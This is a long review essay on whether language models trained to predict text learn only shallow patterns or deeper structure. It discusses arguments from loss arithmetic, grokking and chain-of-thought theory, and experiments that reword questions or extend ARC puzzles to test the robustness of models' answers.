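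A model could also lower its loss by memorising, which is one of the shortcuts that worry critics. Gwern argues that, with enough data, memorising becomes less efficient than learning a general method. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, but it can't store every sum on the internet.

Gwern admits that this reasoning alone never convinced him. Many algorithms can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. There might also be too little text to teach a model logic, or a model might use all its capacity on surface patterns and stored facts. He changed his mind because GPT-3 was so much better than GPT-2, so his case rests on how bigger models performed as well as on the theory.

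### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that learning to predict text can take a model beyond human ability, even though people wrote most of the text it learns from. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors, as in "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list only had to multiply. To predict the second number from the first, a model has to factor 8,633, and nobody knows a fast way to do that when the primes are large.

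Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists didn't know before the experiment. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict word by word. Predicting which mistakes people will make can take more knowledge than making them. He concludes that predicting human text is harder than being human.

The example with prime numbers is hard because the list gives the product before its factors. If the factors came first, the model would only need to multiply. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If a record of a chess game names the winner at the top, a good enough predictor could use this to produce better moves than the players it learned from. Another commenter replied that a program built to win at chess would still beat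 the predictor easily, because the predictor uses its computation to model human players.

The more serious objection is that training a model on a hard task doesn't necessarily make it good at that task. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. A commenter compared text prediction to a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player can still win a third of the time by guessing. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the task doesn't limit models to human ability, but how capable a model becomes depends on its size, data and training.

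### One token in a thousand

Suppose a deep property, such as which characters in a story know a secret, matters for one token in 1,000. Suppose also that a model that detects it gives the right token eight times as much probability in those cases, say 1/2 instead of 1/16. This lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 3 bits, so the average loss falls by 0.003 bits per token. If the average was 2 bits, this is a reduction of 0.15%.

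The reward for learning the property is small but persistent. A trillion tokens of training text contain a billion places where the property matters, and at each of them the model's loss is higher than necessary. But an improvement on ordinary words worth 0.01 bits per token would lower the total loss more than three times as much as learning the property would. A model with limited capacity may therefore improve mainly on ordinary words for a long time first.

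Reducing the loss also takes a lot of computation. According to a formula for GPT-3 that Gwern quotes, loss is proportional to C^(−0.048), where C is the computation used in training. Multiplying C by 1,000 lowers the loss by 28%, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much computation. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that better algorithms don't change the shape of this relationship. A year of algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given quality to about a third, but each further gain in quality still requires multiplying the computation by as much as before.

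Nostalgebraist grants that scaling could eventually give a model a large fraction of human abilities but, unlike the enthusiasts, he sees no reason to think that they will arrive at a useful speed. In the worst case, the model would gain all of them only through a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

On the other hand, a tiny change in average loss can make a large practical difference. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* makes this point about the last few tokens that a model gets wrong. One wrong step invalidates a 1,000-token proof, but correcting it may improve the model's total loss by only a few bits. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging over tokens hides useful information, and reports that also using the losses on individual tokens gives better forecasts of how models will do on particular tasks. Average loss is therefore a poor guide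 to depth, since a small fall may come partly from learning an important deep property or entirely from better guesses about punctuation.

### Simple statistics come first

The loss argument implies that models should learn simple regularities before complex ones, which researchers can check by testing a network at different points in its training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method). The classifiers first used average pixel values and correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later used patterns involving more pixels at once.

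Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) extended the test to language in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They used Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They counted how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens occurred in Pythia's training text, and used the counts to generate two kinds of nonsense. The first kind had tokens in the same proportions as the training text but in random order. In the second, each token depended only on the one before it. They then measured how well each saved copy predicted the nonsense.

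The models' loss on the nonsense fell at first, reaching a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, earlier for single tokens than for pairs. It then rose until about step 1,000, which suggests that the models had begun to base their predictions on connections that real text has and the nonsense lacks. Later the loss fell again. By then, the larger models could apparently use the start of a sequence to predict what sort of nonsense would follow. In the smaller models the loss later went back up, and Belrose and colleagues speculate that these models had too little capacity to retain both the early statistics and what they learned afterwards.

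They also edited images so that the averages and pairwise correlations of the pixels matched those of a different category, for example trucks instead of birds. Early in training, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new category, compared with 10% for random guessing. The networks largely stopped making this mistake as training went on.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interactions among more than two tokens. An interaction of order *k* is a regularity that involves *k* tokens jointly and doesn't reduce to regularities among fewer of them. Counting such combinations quickly becomes impossible as *k* grows, so the researchers built simplified networks that, with *n* layers, can capture interactions only up to order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. This limit is two tokens for one layer, three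 for two layers and five for three. They used these networks to imitate a collection of Wikipedia articles while preserving interactions only up to a chosen order.

They then trained a small BERT-style model on the real articles and tested it on the imitations. For about 20 passes through the data, its loss was nearly the same on all the imitations. After about 60 passes, it had stopped improving on those with only low-order interactions but was still improving on those with higher orders. Hanson's low-order correlations thus describe a language model's knowledge well early in training but poorly by the end. Still, an interaction among a handful of tokens is far simpler than the plot of a novel, and these experiments can't show that learning continues to that depth.

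Newer work supports the general order but raises doubts about the reason for it. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, cites a 2025 finding by Chang and Bergen that language models form a subnetwork for predicting pairs of tokens early in training. It also says that models may learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are frequent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that models learn facts only after a long plateau, which depends on how often the people and things concerned appear in the data.

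If frequency is what matters, the loss argument still holds, because it depends on how much a pattern lowers the loss. But "shallow first, deep later" would be only a rule of thumb, since a model could learn a common deep property, such as whether a character is still alive, before it learned to spell a rare surname.

### Delayed understanding

Sometimes a network memorises first and finds the rule much later, which researchers call grokking. In a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues, a transformer with roughly 200,000 parameters learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 at 113, so 112 + 3 = 2. The network soon got almost all its training examples right but failed on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After much more training, its error on new examples suddenly fell almost to zero.

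The researchers then worked out the network's method, which no one had programmed into it. The network treated each number as a rotation, like an hour on a clock face. If the number *a* corresponds to an angle of 2π*a*/113, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, as arithmetic modulo 113 requires. The network combined the angles using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

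Grokking is a counterexample to the idea that a network always stops once it has found a shortcut. But it supports the loss argument less than it first appears to, because the network's training loss was already close to zero while it was still memorising, so switching to a better method could hardly reduce it further. In most explanations, the switch comes from another part of the training procedure, which favours small parameters and therefore economical solutions. Every example in the task also followed the same rule, and the network saw the same examples thousands of times. Ordinary text is much messier, and a large language model rarely sees the same page that often.

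### Steps before an answer

Even when training strongly rewards a model for detecting a deep property, the model may be unable to do so, because its fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can compute before producing each token. Li, Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of the following problem.

A ball is under the first of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 3 and 5. The ball moves to position 2, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends up in position 3. To work out where each swap leaves the ball, you need to know where it was after the previous swap.

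A model doesn't need a separate layer for every swap. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that ten rounds would be enough for 1,024 swaps. But the number of layers is fixed and the list can be any length, so this method will fail on a long enough list. If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, every other method that answers immediately will fail too.

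Chain of thought avoids the problem. The model writes "2, 5, 5, 3", working out each number from only the previous number and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from this as the number of written steps grows with the input length, *n*.

| Written steps | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a suitable transformer could compute |
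|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that it can split into parts and solve in parallel |
| In proportion to log *n* | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to *n* | About 1,000 | The final position of the ball, and anything else that takes a fixed amount of memory and one pass through the input |
| In proportion to a power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of *n* |

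The last row includes checking a formal proof in which every step is written out, so these theorems don't rule out detecting a hidden division by zero. They give less reason to expect success on problems like Lunt's random games, where the number of possible states grows exponentially. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for so many steps is likely to be impractical.

Their theorems describe what a transformer with ideal parameters could do, not what training will produce, and some of them assume a simplified form of attention. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) partly fill this gap with experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which a network can do in parallel because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. The other three, including combining a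 sequence of rearrangements as in the cup problem, seem to require steps that depend on earlier ones. On these three tasks, the networks needed many layers or failed without chain of thought, but needed only a few layers with it.

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, rewarding correct final answers. In one such model, this training helped a little even when the chain of thought stayed the same length. It helped much more by allowing the model to make good use of chains about 30 times longer. Models may also be able to add steps without writing them out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses recurrent designs like those Lunt's critic had in mind, which run their layers repeatedly. In theory, such a network can do whatever deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds.

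Depth also seems to matter within a single forward pass. In *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, Hu and Franke gave models questions that have an obvious but wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hu and Franke used the logit lens, a method that shows what a model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. At early layers, the intuitive answer was more likely than the correct one, even when the model's final answer was correct. Prompts, including ones about someone's personality or physical state, could also shift models towards either kind of answer. Hu and Franke call the evidence suggestive. It fits the idea that a model can correct a shallow first response if it has enough layers left, but an early layer's output may not work like a person's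 first guess.

### "Just" predicting text

In a 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald objects to the common criticism that language models are "just" matching patterns or "just" completing text. He accepts that models do both and often rely on memory, but he argues that the word "just" implies, without argument, that a model can't learn general rules or represent anything about the world. His counterexamples include grokking and studies of small models that learned a board game from records of moves and turned out to represent the board internally.

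In Grunewald's thought experiment, a hundred thousand chimpanzees live in isolation and have to guess missing words in text from the internet. Only the best 1% have offspring, and this continues for a trillion years. The first useful mutation might make a chimpanzee choose "the" very often. A later one might lead it to complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Eventually, selection might favour animals that can do mathematics or understand the people who wrote the texts, because these abilities help with the guessing. Human evolution is a precedent, since it selected for reproduction and produced people who can do algebra.

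Grunewald calls this story very speculative. A particularly important difference seems to be that evolution could completely redesign the chimpanzee's brain over a trillion years, while training only adjusts the parameters of a network whose layers the developers have already fixed. He doesn't claim that current designs will reach general intelligence, and he asks for caution both from people who say that a model will never do something and from people who predict that it will.

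Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues more confidently that a general-purpose network can learn a language by predicting text if it can track connections between distant words, and that current models prove it. Critics have faulted these models for failing to draw the tree diagrams that some linguists use to show sentence structure. Lupyan answers that his five-year-old speaks perfectly well without being able to draw one either.

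He also writes that models trained only to predict the next token give higher probability to grammatical sentences but seem unable to label a sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical. They also struggle to write sentences that are grammatical but completely meaningless. Both abilities seem to emerge after a small amount of further training on questions and instructions, even when none of the examples concern grammar. In an informal test, people rated nonsense sentences by OpenAI's GPT-5 about as meaningless as those written by adults. So a model may contain information before it can report it, and a test of the earlier model would have set the limit too low.

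Lupyan is less persuasive when he asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could all have mistaken parroting for competent language use. The number of users shows that models are useful and fluent, which few people now dispute, but it is weak evidence about whether a long argument holds together. Most users probably read quickly and ask for things they can't easily check. Constantin's acquaintances found nothing wrong with GPT-2's samples even when they were looking for flaws.

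### Where the limit could stop

Even if the limit has moved a long way, it may not keep moving, partly because rare properties give a model little to learn from. In the earlier example, a property that mattered for one token in 1,000 came up a billion times in a trillion tokens. If it mattered for one token in a billion, it would come up only 1,000 times, spread across all the data and mixed with everything else that affects those tokens. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes a model as learning a "shadow" of its data. The shadow's detail depends on the model's capacity, how well the signal stands out from the noise, and whether the training method can find a good solution.

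In the dialogue *will scaling work*, an imagined sceptic makes a related complaint that models need more text than a person would see in 20,000 years and still reason poorly. The claim about reasoning is much less convincing now, but the one about data holds up better, since people learn to follow a plot from far less text. The believer in the dialogue replies that results have improved consistently as developers scaled models up over eight orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to expect more improvement, but it doesn't show how much deep structure the remaining text contains.

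Another reason is that an accurate prediction of what people will write can be false, which is the main point of *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025). If people usually follow a certain question with a mistaken answer, a better predictor will give that answer more reliably. Improvements in prediction at first come mostly from knowing more about the world, but later they may come from knowing more about exactly how people get things wrong. The essay compares this to children who say "goed" because they have found a rule, and then learn the irregular form that other people use. A perfect predictor would reproduce all such irregularities, including people's mistakes.

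According to the same essay, text may not always be enough to identify what produced it. Many different accounts of human psychology could fit everything on the internet, and even a perfect reasoner would have to divide its confidence among them. Scientists can run experiments to help choose between such accounts, but a model that learns from a fixed collection of text can't. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point that prediction has no ceiling at human level, because a task may reward superhuman insight without providing the information that the insight requires.

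Reinforcement learning takes a model beyond a fixed collection of training data, because the model produces new attempts and learns from the successful ones. But this requires some way to identify the successes, and *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* predicts that progress will stall where no one can judge the results. The limit would then move further for some deep properties than for others. A program can check a formal proof or run a piece of code, so training can continue to reward depth in proofs and code. It is much harder to check whether a novel's plot is coherent, especially for raters who skim.

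## Do answers survive a change of wording?

Rewording a question without changing its right answer should change the response of a model that has learned only which words go with which answers, but should make little difference to one that has worked out what the answer depends on. The fixed-limit view therefore predicts that accuracy will fall sharply whenever a tester removes familiar cues, and that it will fall just as much in newer models. The moving-limit view also allows for a fall, since every model has some limit, but predicts that the fall will shrink from one model generation to the next.

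A surface-change test takes questions that a model answers well and edits them in ways that either preserve the right answer or change it. Suppose the question is "Tom is taller than Ann. Who is shorter?" A tester can rename the people Priya and Jonas, or put the facts in a table, without changing which person is shorter. Replacing "shorter" with "taller" alters only one word but reverses the answer. A model that relies on surface features may pick a different person after the first kind of edit and the same person after the second.

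Psychologists used this method long before language models existed. In the early 1900s, a German horse known as Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst kept the sums the same but had people ask them who didn't know the answers, and the horse stopped getting them right. It had been watching its questioners for signs of when to stop tapping. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards a calculating horse of that period as a cautionary tale for AI and wants researchers to adapt the methods that psychologists use on animals and babies.

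### Words in common

HANS, a 2019 test, exposed BERT's reliance on shared words. BERT scored well below chance only on items where the shared words suggested the wrong answer. Such an item would ask whether "The judge near the lawyer smiled" implies "The lawyer smiled". All the words of the second sentence appear in the first, in the same order, but it was the judge who smiled.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked newer models similar trick questions in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the words "the man hunted the deer" in a row, although the deer is the subject of "ran". The question was whether the man hunted the deer, and the correct answer was "no". Each tricky sentence had a plain counterpart, in this case "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted".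 The question and the correct answer stayed the same, so each pair tests whether a model's answer survives a change of wording.

OpenAI's GPT-5, set to think only briefly, correctly answered 32% of the questions about sentences like the one with the deer. It averaged 46.8% on four types of "garden-path" sentence, which lead readers into a wrong parse they then have to abandon, and 93.7% on three other difficult structures, such as clauses nested inside clauses. With high reasoning effort, it gained between 29 and 55 percentage points on each garden-path type, and its average over all seven structures reached 88.9%. The parameters were the same in both conditions, so the low scores came from how little the model computed before answering.

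Size had no such clear effect. The 90-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama scored 33.3% on garden-path sentences, while the 11-billion version scored 60.3%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives about 50%, so the larger model was probably misreading the sentences in the way they invite, and the smaller one may have been guessing. Thinking made the weakest models worse, with Alibaba's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen losing 25.7 points on average.

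People did worse than almost all of the models. They averaged 28.3% overall and 13.3% on sentences like the one with the deer. But Amouyal and colleagues showed them each word for only 400 milliseconds, didn't let them go back, and marked a response wrong if it took more than five seconds, so this baseline reflects reading under time pressure. The answer key is also strict, because the sentence doesn't say what the man was hunting, and a reader could suspect it was the deer without misreading the grammar. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that anyone who is misled by overlapping words must be unable to parse a sentence.

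### Likely and unlikely answers

Another kind of cue is how ordinary the right answer sounds. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned that because models learn by predicting text (autoregression), they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded the cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

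They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. For example, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet is over 100 times more common on the internet than one that moves them 12 places. Pig Latin, a children's game of rearranging the sounds of words, likewise has a standard version and rarer ones.

OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, came out in September 2024. The same researchers tested it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

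| Task | Model | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher (likely or unlikely message) | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Decode a cipher (likely or unlikely message) | o1 | 92% | 47% |
| Reverse a list of words (likely or unlikely result) | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare version) | GPT-4 | 42% | 23% |
| Form an acronym from first or second letters | o1 | 100% | 99.9% |

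With o1, the gap in scores between common and rare tasks almost disappeared at first, but it came back when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. o1 also still scored lower when the correct answer was unlikely, on all four tasks where they tested this. Even when it got both versions of a task right, it tended to write more intermediate text if the answer was unlikely, and in some cases if the task was rare, so versions with equal scores can still differ in difficulty for the model.

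GPT-4 had some ability to use the cipher, because guessing alone would not get 13% of unlikely sentences right. If one wrong letter spoils the answer, a decoder that gets each letter right 97% of the time, independently, will get a 60-letter sentence right only 16% of the time. When the message is ordinary English, the decoder can correct many of its errors from context, so part of the gap between likely and unlikely sentences may come from good guessing on the likely ones.

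In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, had to decode "udnler coptzh" by moving every letter back three places, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". The model described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". It must have applied the cipher to the second word, because knowledge of English could not have supplied that gibberish. It got the first two letters of the other word right, then wrongly changed the rest to resemble familiar English text.

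"Embers of Autoregression" argues that some tasks are harder for models than others, and explicitly does not claim that any are impossible. Because the paper was comparing difficulty, it mostly used plain prompts without a chain of thought, which would have been unfair in a test of the best a model can do. Its results support the fixed-limit view less than people often assume, and the scores come from models that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

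Tests in mathematics had a similar history. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turns word problems into templates. In "A baker makes 12 loaves and sells 5", for example, the person, the goods and the numbers become blanks, and a program fills them and computes the new answer. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) recount in *PotARCin* that GSM-Symbolic revealed models were sensitive to these small changes.

Later models have solved problems with no familiar version to recall. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* mentions gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in one attempt in May 2026. These results show that a model can sometimes reason well beyond a template, but not how reliably it would solve a hundred variants of an easy problem.

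The same essay describes a dispute over a paper in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls those results wrong and attributes them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but that it would be interesting to revisit the results. His claim is an insider's report, and no published numbers support it yet.

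### How to read a drop

Suppose a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions falls from 90% to 80% after a tester removes a cue. Let *d* be the share of questions the model can work out without the cue, and assume it always gets these right. Let *c* be how often the cue gives the right answer on the others. The original accuracy is *d* + (1 − *d*)*c*. Without the cue, the model has to guess on the others, so its accuracy is *d* + (1 − *d*)/2. Setting these to 0.9 and 0.8 gives *d* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.75, so the model works out 60% of the questions and uses the cue on the rest. If the questions were open-ended and guesses were never right, *d* would be 0.8. Only a fall to 50% on the yes-or-no questions would suggest that the model had relied on the cue for all of them.

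This calculation is crude, because a model can use both a rule and a cue on the same question, as GPT-4o apparently did with the cipher. Still, it shows why a ten-point fall is evidence that a model is sensitive to surface features but poor evidence that it uses nothing deeper.

Models also change their answers when the question stays the same. On a test that Beger and colleagues ran twice, GPT-5.4 passed 185 of 400 tasks the first time and 188 the second, but it passed only 146 tasks both times. In each run, it failed about a fifth of the tasks it passed in the other. A researcher who had reworded the tasks between runs could easily have blamed the wording for these differences. A test of surface changes therefore needs a control in which the model answers the original questions again.

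The altered questions may also be harder, or even unfair. In one puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each row of a three-by-three grid contains a grey cell whose position determines the colour of the row. One program for generating new examples extends the rule to wider grids by dividing them into three regions. That extension fits the original examples, but they don't show what to do with a wider grid, so a solver has little reason to think of it. When Beger and colleagues used this program to check the rules that models had written for ARC puzzles, accuracy fell to about 3%, and most people would presumably fail as well.

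Without a human baseline, such unfairness is hard to distinguish from a weakness of the model. If the original questions were in the training data, the model may have memorized their answers, in which case the drop measures memorization. Developers may also train the next model on the altered questions once they are published, and the drop will then disappear whether or not the model has learned anything deeper. Programs that generate fresh questions reduce this risk, though developers can still train a model on others of the same type.

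### Who ran away from the reporters?

*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026), a study of Turkish with a human baseline, used sentences such as one that translates as "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong." In Turkish, the words about running away come before both nouns and could grammatically describe either person. Common knowledge suggests that the model is more likely to have run away. The study kept the grammar the same across 40 sentences and varied which person was more plausible. This is close to a test that changes the right answer while barely changing the wording, except that both readings remain possible.

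Eighty-six native speakers read the sentences and chose between the two people. They chose the person in the bodyguard's position 65.2% of the time when plausibility favoured that person and 26.3% of the time when it favoured the other, a shift of 38.9 percentage points.

For the language models, Karakaş wrote two short continuations of each sentence, one for each reading, and calculated which had the higher probability per token under each model. A small GPT-2-type Turkish model preferred the bodyguard's position in 30% of cases, whichever reading was plausible. A 1.5-billion-parameter model adapted to Turkish went from 50% to 60%, a shift in the right direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3-30B, the most capable of the three, shifted the wrong way, from 90% to 70%.

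The subtitle's claim that humans succeed and large language models do not goes well beyond these results. The study tested Qwen3 on ten sentences of each kind, so the model's reversal amounts to nine choices against seven. The size of its preferences also differed in the wrong direction, and that difference was statistically detectable (p ≈ 0.03), but it too rests on twenty sentences. The study also left out the strongest models for Turkish, as Karakaş acknowledges. The people answered a question, whereas the study only scored the models' continuations and did not let them write a chain of thought. GPT-5's results on garden-path sentences suggest that this could matter a great deal. The study is better evidence about how these three language models weigh continuations than about whether they know that models run away from reporters.

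### Stating a rule and using it

A tester can also keep the concept the same and change the task. Someone who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can usually recognise one, repair one with a missing syllable, and write one, even if it isn't good. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models. The title refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress the empress of Russia.

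Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways, and someone who answers the key questions correctly is unlikely to have one of those misunderstandings. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they might pass the same exam and still fail to apply the concept. To test this, the researchers asked models that could define a concept to classify examples of it, produce new ones under constraints, and edit existing ones. Some models misapplied concepts they had defined correctly.

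Beger and colleagues applied this idea to ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Their version, PotARCin, adds five tasks that use the same rule. The model has to write a program that carries out the rule, identify which of five pairs of grids follow it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

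The models tested were GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. On 400 well-known ARC puzzles, they produced the right grid in 63% to 89% of cases but passed all five additional tests on 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. The results were better than multiplying the pass rates would predict, by 7 to 19 points on the well-known puzzles, because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

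A more informative comparison used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it took the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when it took one type of test five times. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of the failures. One of the five tests, making up a new pair, accounts for nearly all of the remaining difference. Without that test, the rates are 15.0% and 14.4%.

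Beger and colleagues also report that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its response on another test was wrong, the program and the response agreed in only 21% of cases on the well-known puzzles. This is weaker evidence of contradiction than it seems, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. Each test was also a fresh conversation in which the model couldn't see the program it had written, so it had to infer the rule again each time. That is a weaker kind of inconsistency than a person stating a rule and breaking it a minute later.

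On the new puzzles, even the best model wrote a correct program for only 25%. These puzzles were probably harder than the old ones, and most models were run at low reasoning effort. The only check with people was that at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right grid, so nobody knows how many people would pass all five tests. But the extra tests do measure something the standard score misses, because Kimi had the lowest score for producing grids on the well-known puzzles but passed all five tests almost twice as often as MiniMax.

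### Right grids and intended rules

For years, people often cited ARC as an example of what language models couldn't do. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, concluded that GPT-4 was far from humanlike even on ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles built around ideas such as "inside" and "same or different". The best program in ARC's 2024 competition scored about 54%. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a different set of puzzles at its high-effort setting, and models have since come close to a perfect score on the first version of ARC.

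Chollet and his colleagues responded with a harder second version and then an interactive third one, ARC-AGI-3. In the March 2026 paper introducing it, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best model scored 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the new model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup.

A model may produce the right grid without finding the rule the designer had in mind. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve the 480 ConceptARC tasks and state the rule they used. The models received each grid as rows of digits that stood for colours. At medium effort, o3 produced the right grid for 77.1% of the tasks, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures.

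The researchers then judged every stated rule by hand. In one task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the digits that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happened to give the right grid, but it has nothing to do with the middle and depends on which digit represents which colour. About 27% of o3's right grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

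The difference between o3 and people is less certain than it looks from these numbers. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for right grids, because the rules were unclear or the person hadn't really answered. If all of those people had used unintended rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That assumption is extreme, but if only some of them had, the gap would still shrink. People might also notice patterns in the digits if they had to work from them, which nobody has tested. And a stated rule may not be the one the model used, although it matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

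With pictures, by contrast, o3 often understood the intended rule but failed to draw the right grid, so its accuracy understated its understanding. Even with software tools for analysing images, it produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the tasks, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0%.

Beger and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a newer reasoning model from the end of 2025. They took the public puzzles from the first two versions of ARC and replaced every digit with a symbol, for example 0 with an exclamation mark and 3 with an at sign. The puzzles were otherwise the same, but accuracy was substantially lower on both versions, in each of two runs. The researchers infer that training on ARC had made the model too dependent on digits. That is plausible, though the model may also split a row of symbols into less convenient tokens than a row of digits, which would make the grid harder to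 read. Under either explanation, the model's accuracy still depended on how the puzzles were written.

### Does the method matter?

Mitchell, who worked on both of these ARC studies, accepts that reasoning models get better results than their predecessors, but she told Quanta Magazine that she worries about trust: "You want the right answer for the right reason". A rule about the second smallest digit, for example, stops working when someone renumbers the colours. Bubeck replies that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than about how they do it. That is reasonable for a mathematical proof, because anyone with enough skill can check it without knowing where it came from. Mitchell's concern applies more to answers that nobody can check.

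The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, and thinks its literal content may hardly matter. His laboratory found that replacing the correct intermediate steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't hurt a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. If he is right, a model should do worse as problems become less like its training data, but he also expects training to keep extending the range of problems it can handle. It is therefore hard to distinguish his view from the moving-limit view by scores alone.

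Tal Linzen, another researcher in the essay, wants a system that applies a method reliably, whether or not people call it reasoning. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure this reliability in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

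If a model either knew a puzzle's rule and solved all ten grids or didn't know it and solved none, a score of 63.5% would mean that it solved all ten on about 63.5% of the puzzles. It would solve all ten on only about 1% if each grid were an independent event with a 63.5% chance of success. The actual result lies between the two. Some puzzles are easier than others, which would raise the figure above 1% even if the grids within each puzzle were independent. But on many puzzles the models must have had a rule that was nearly right, or applied the right rule inconsistently. They were best at finding centres and worst at counting, ordering and comparing. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right on puzzles about centres and 33% on puzzles about counting.

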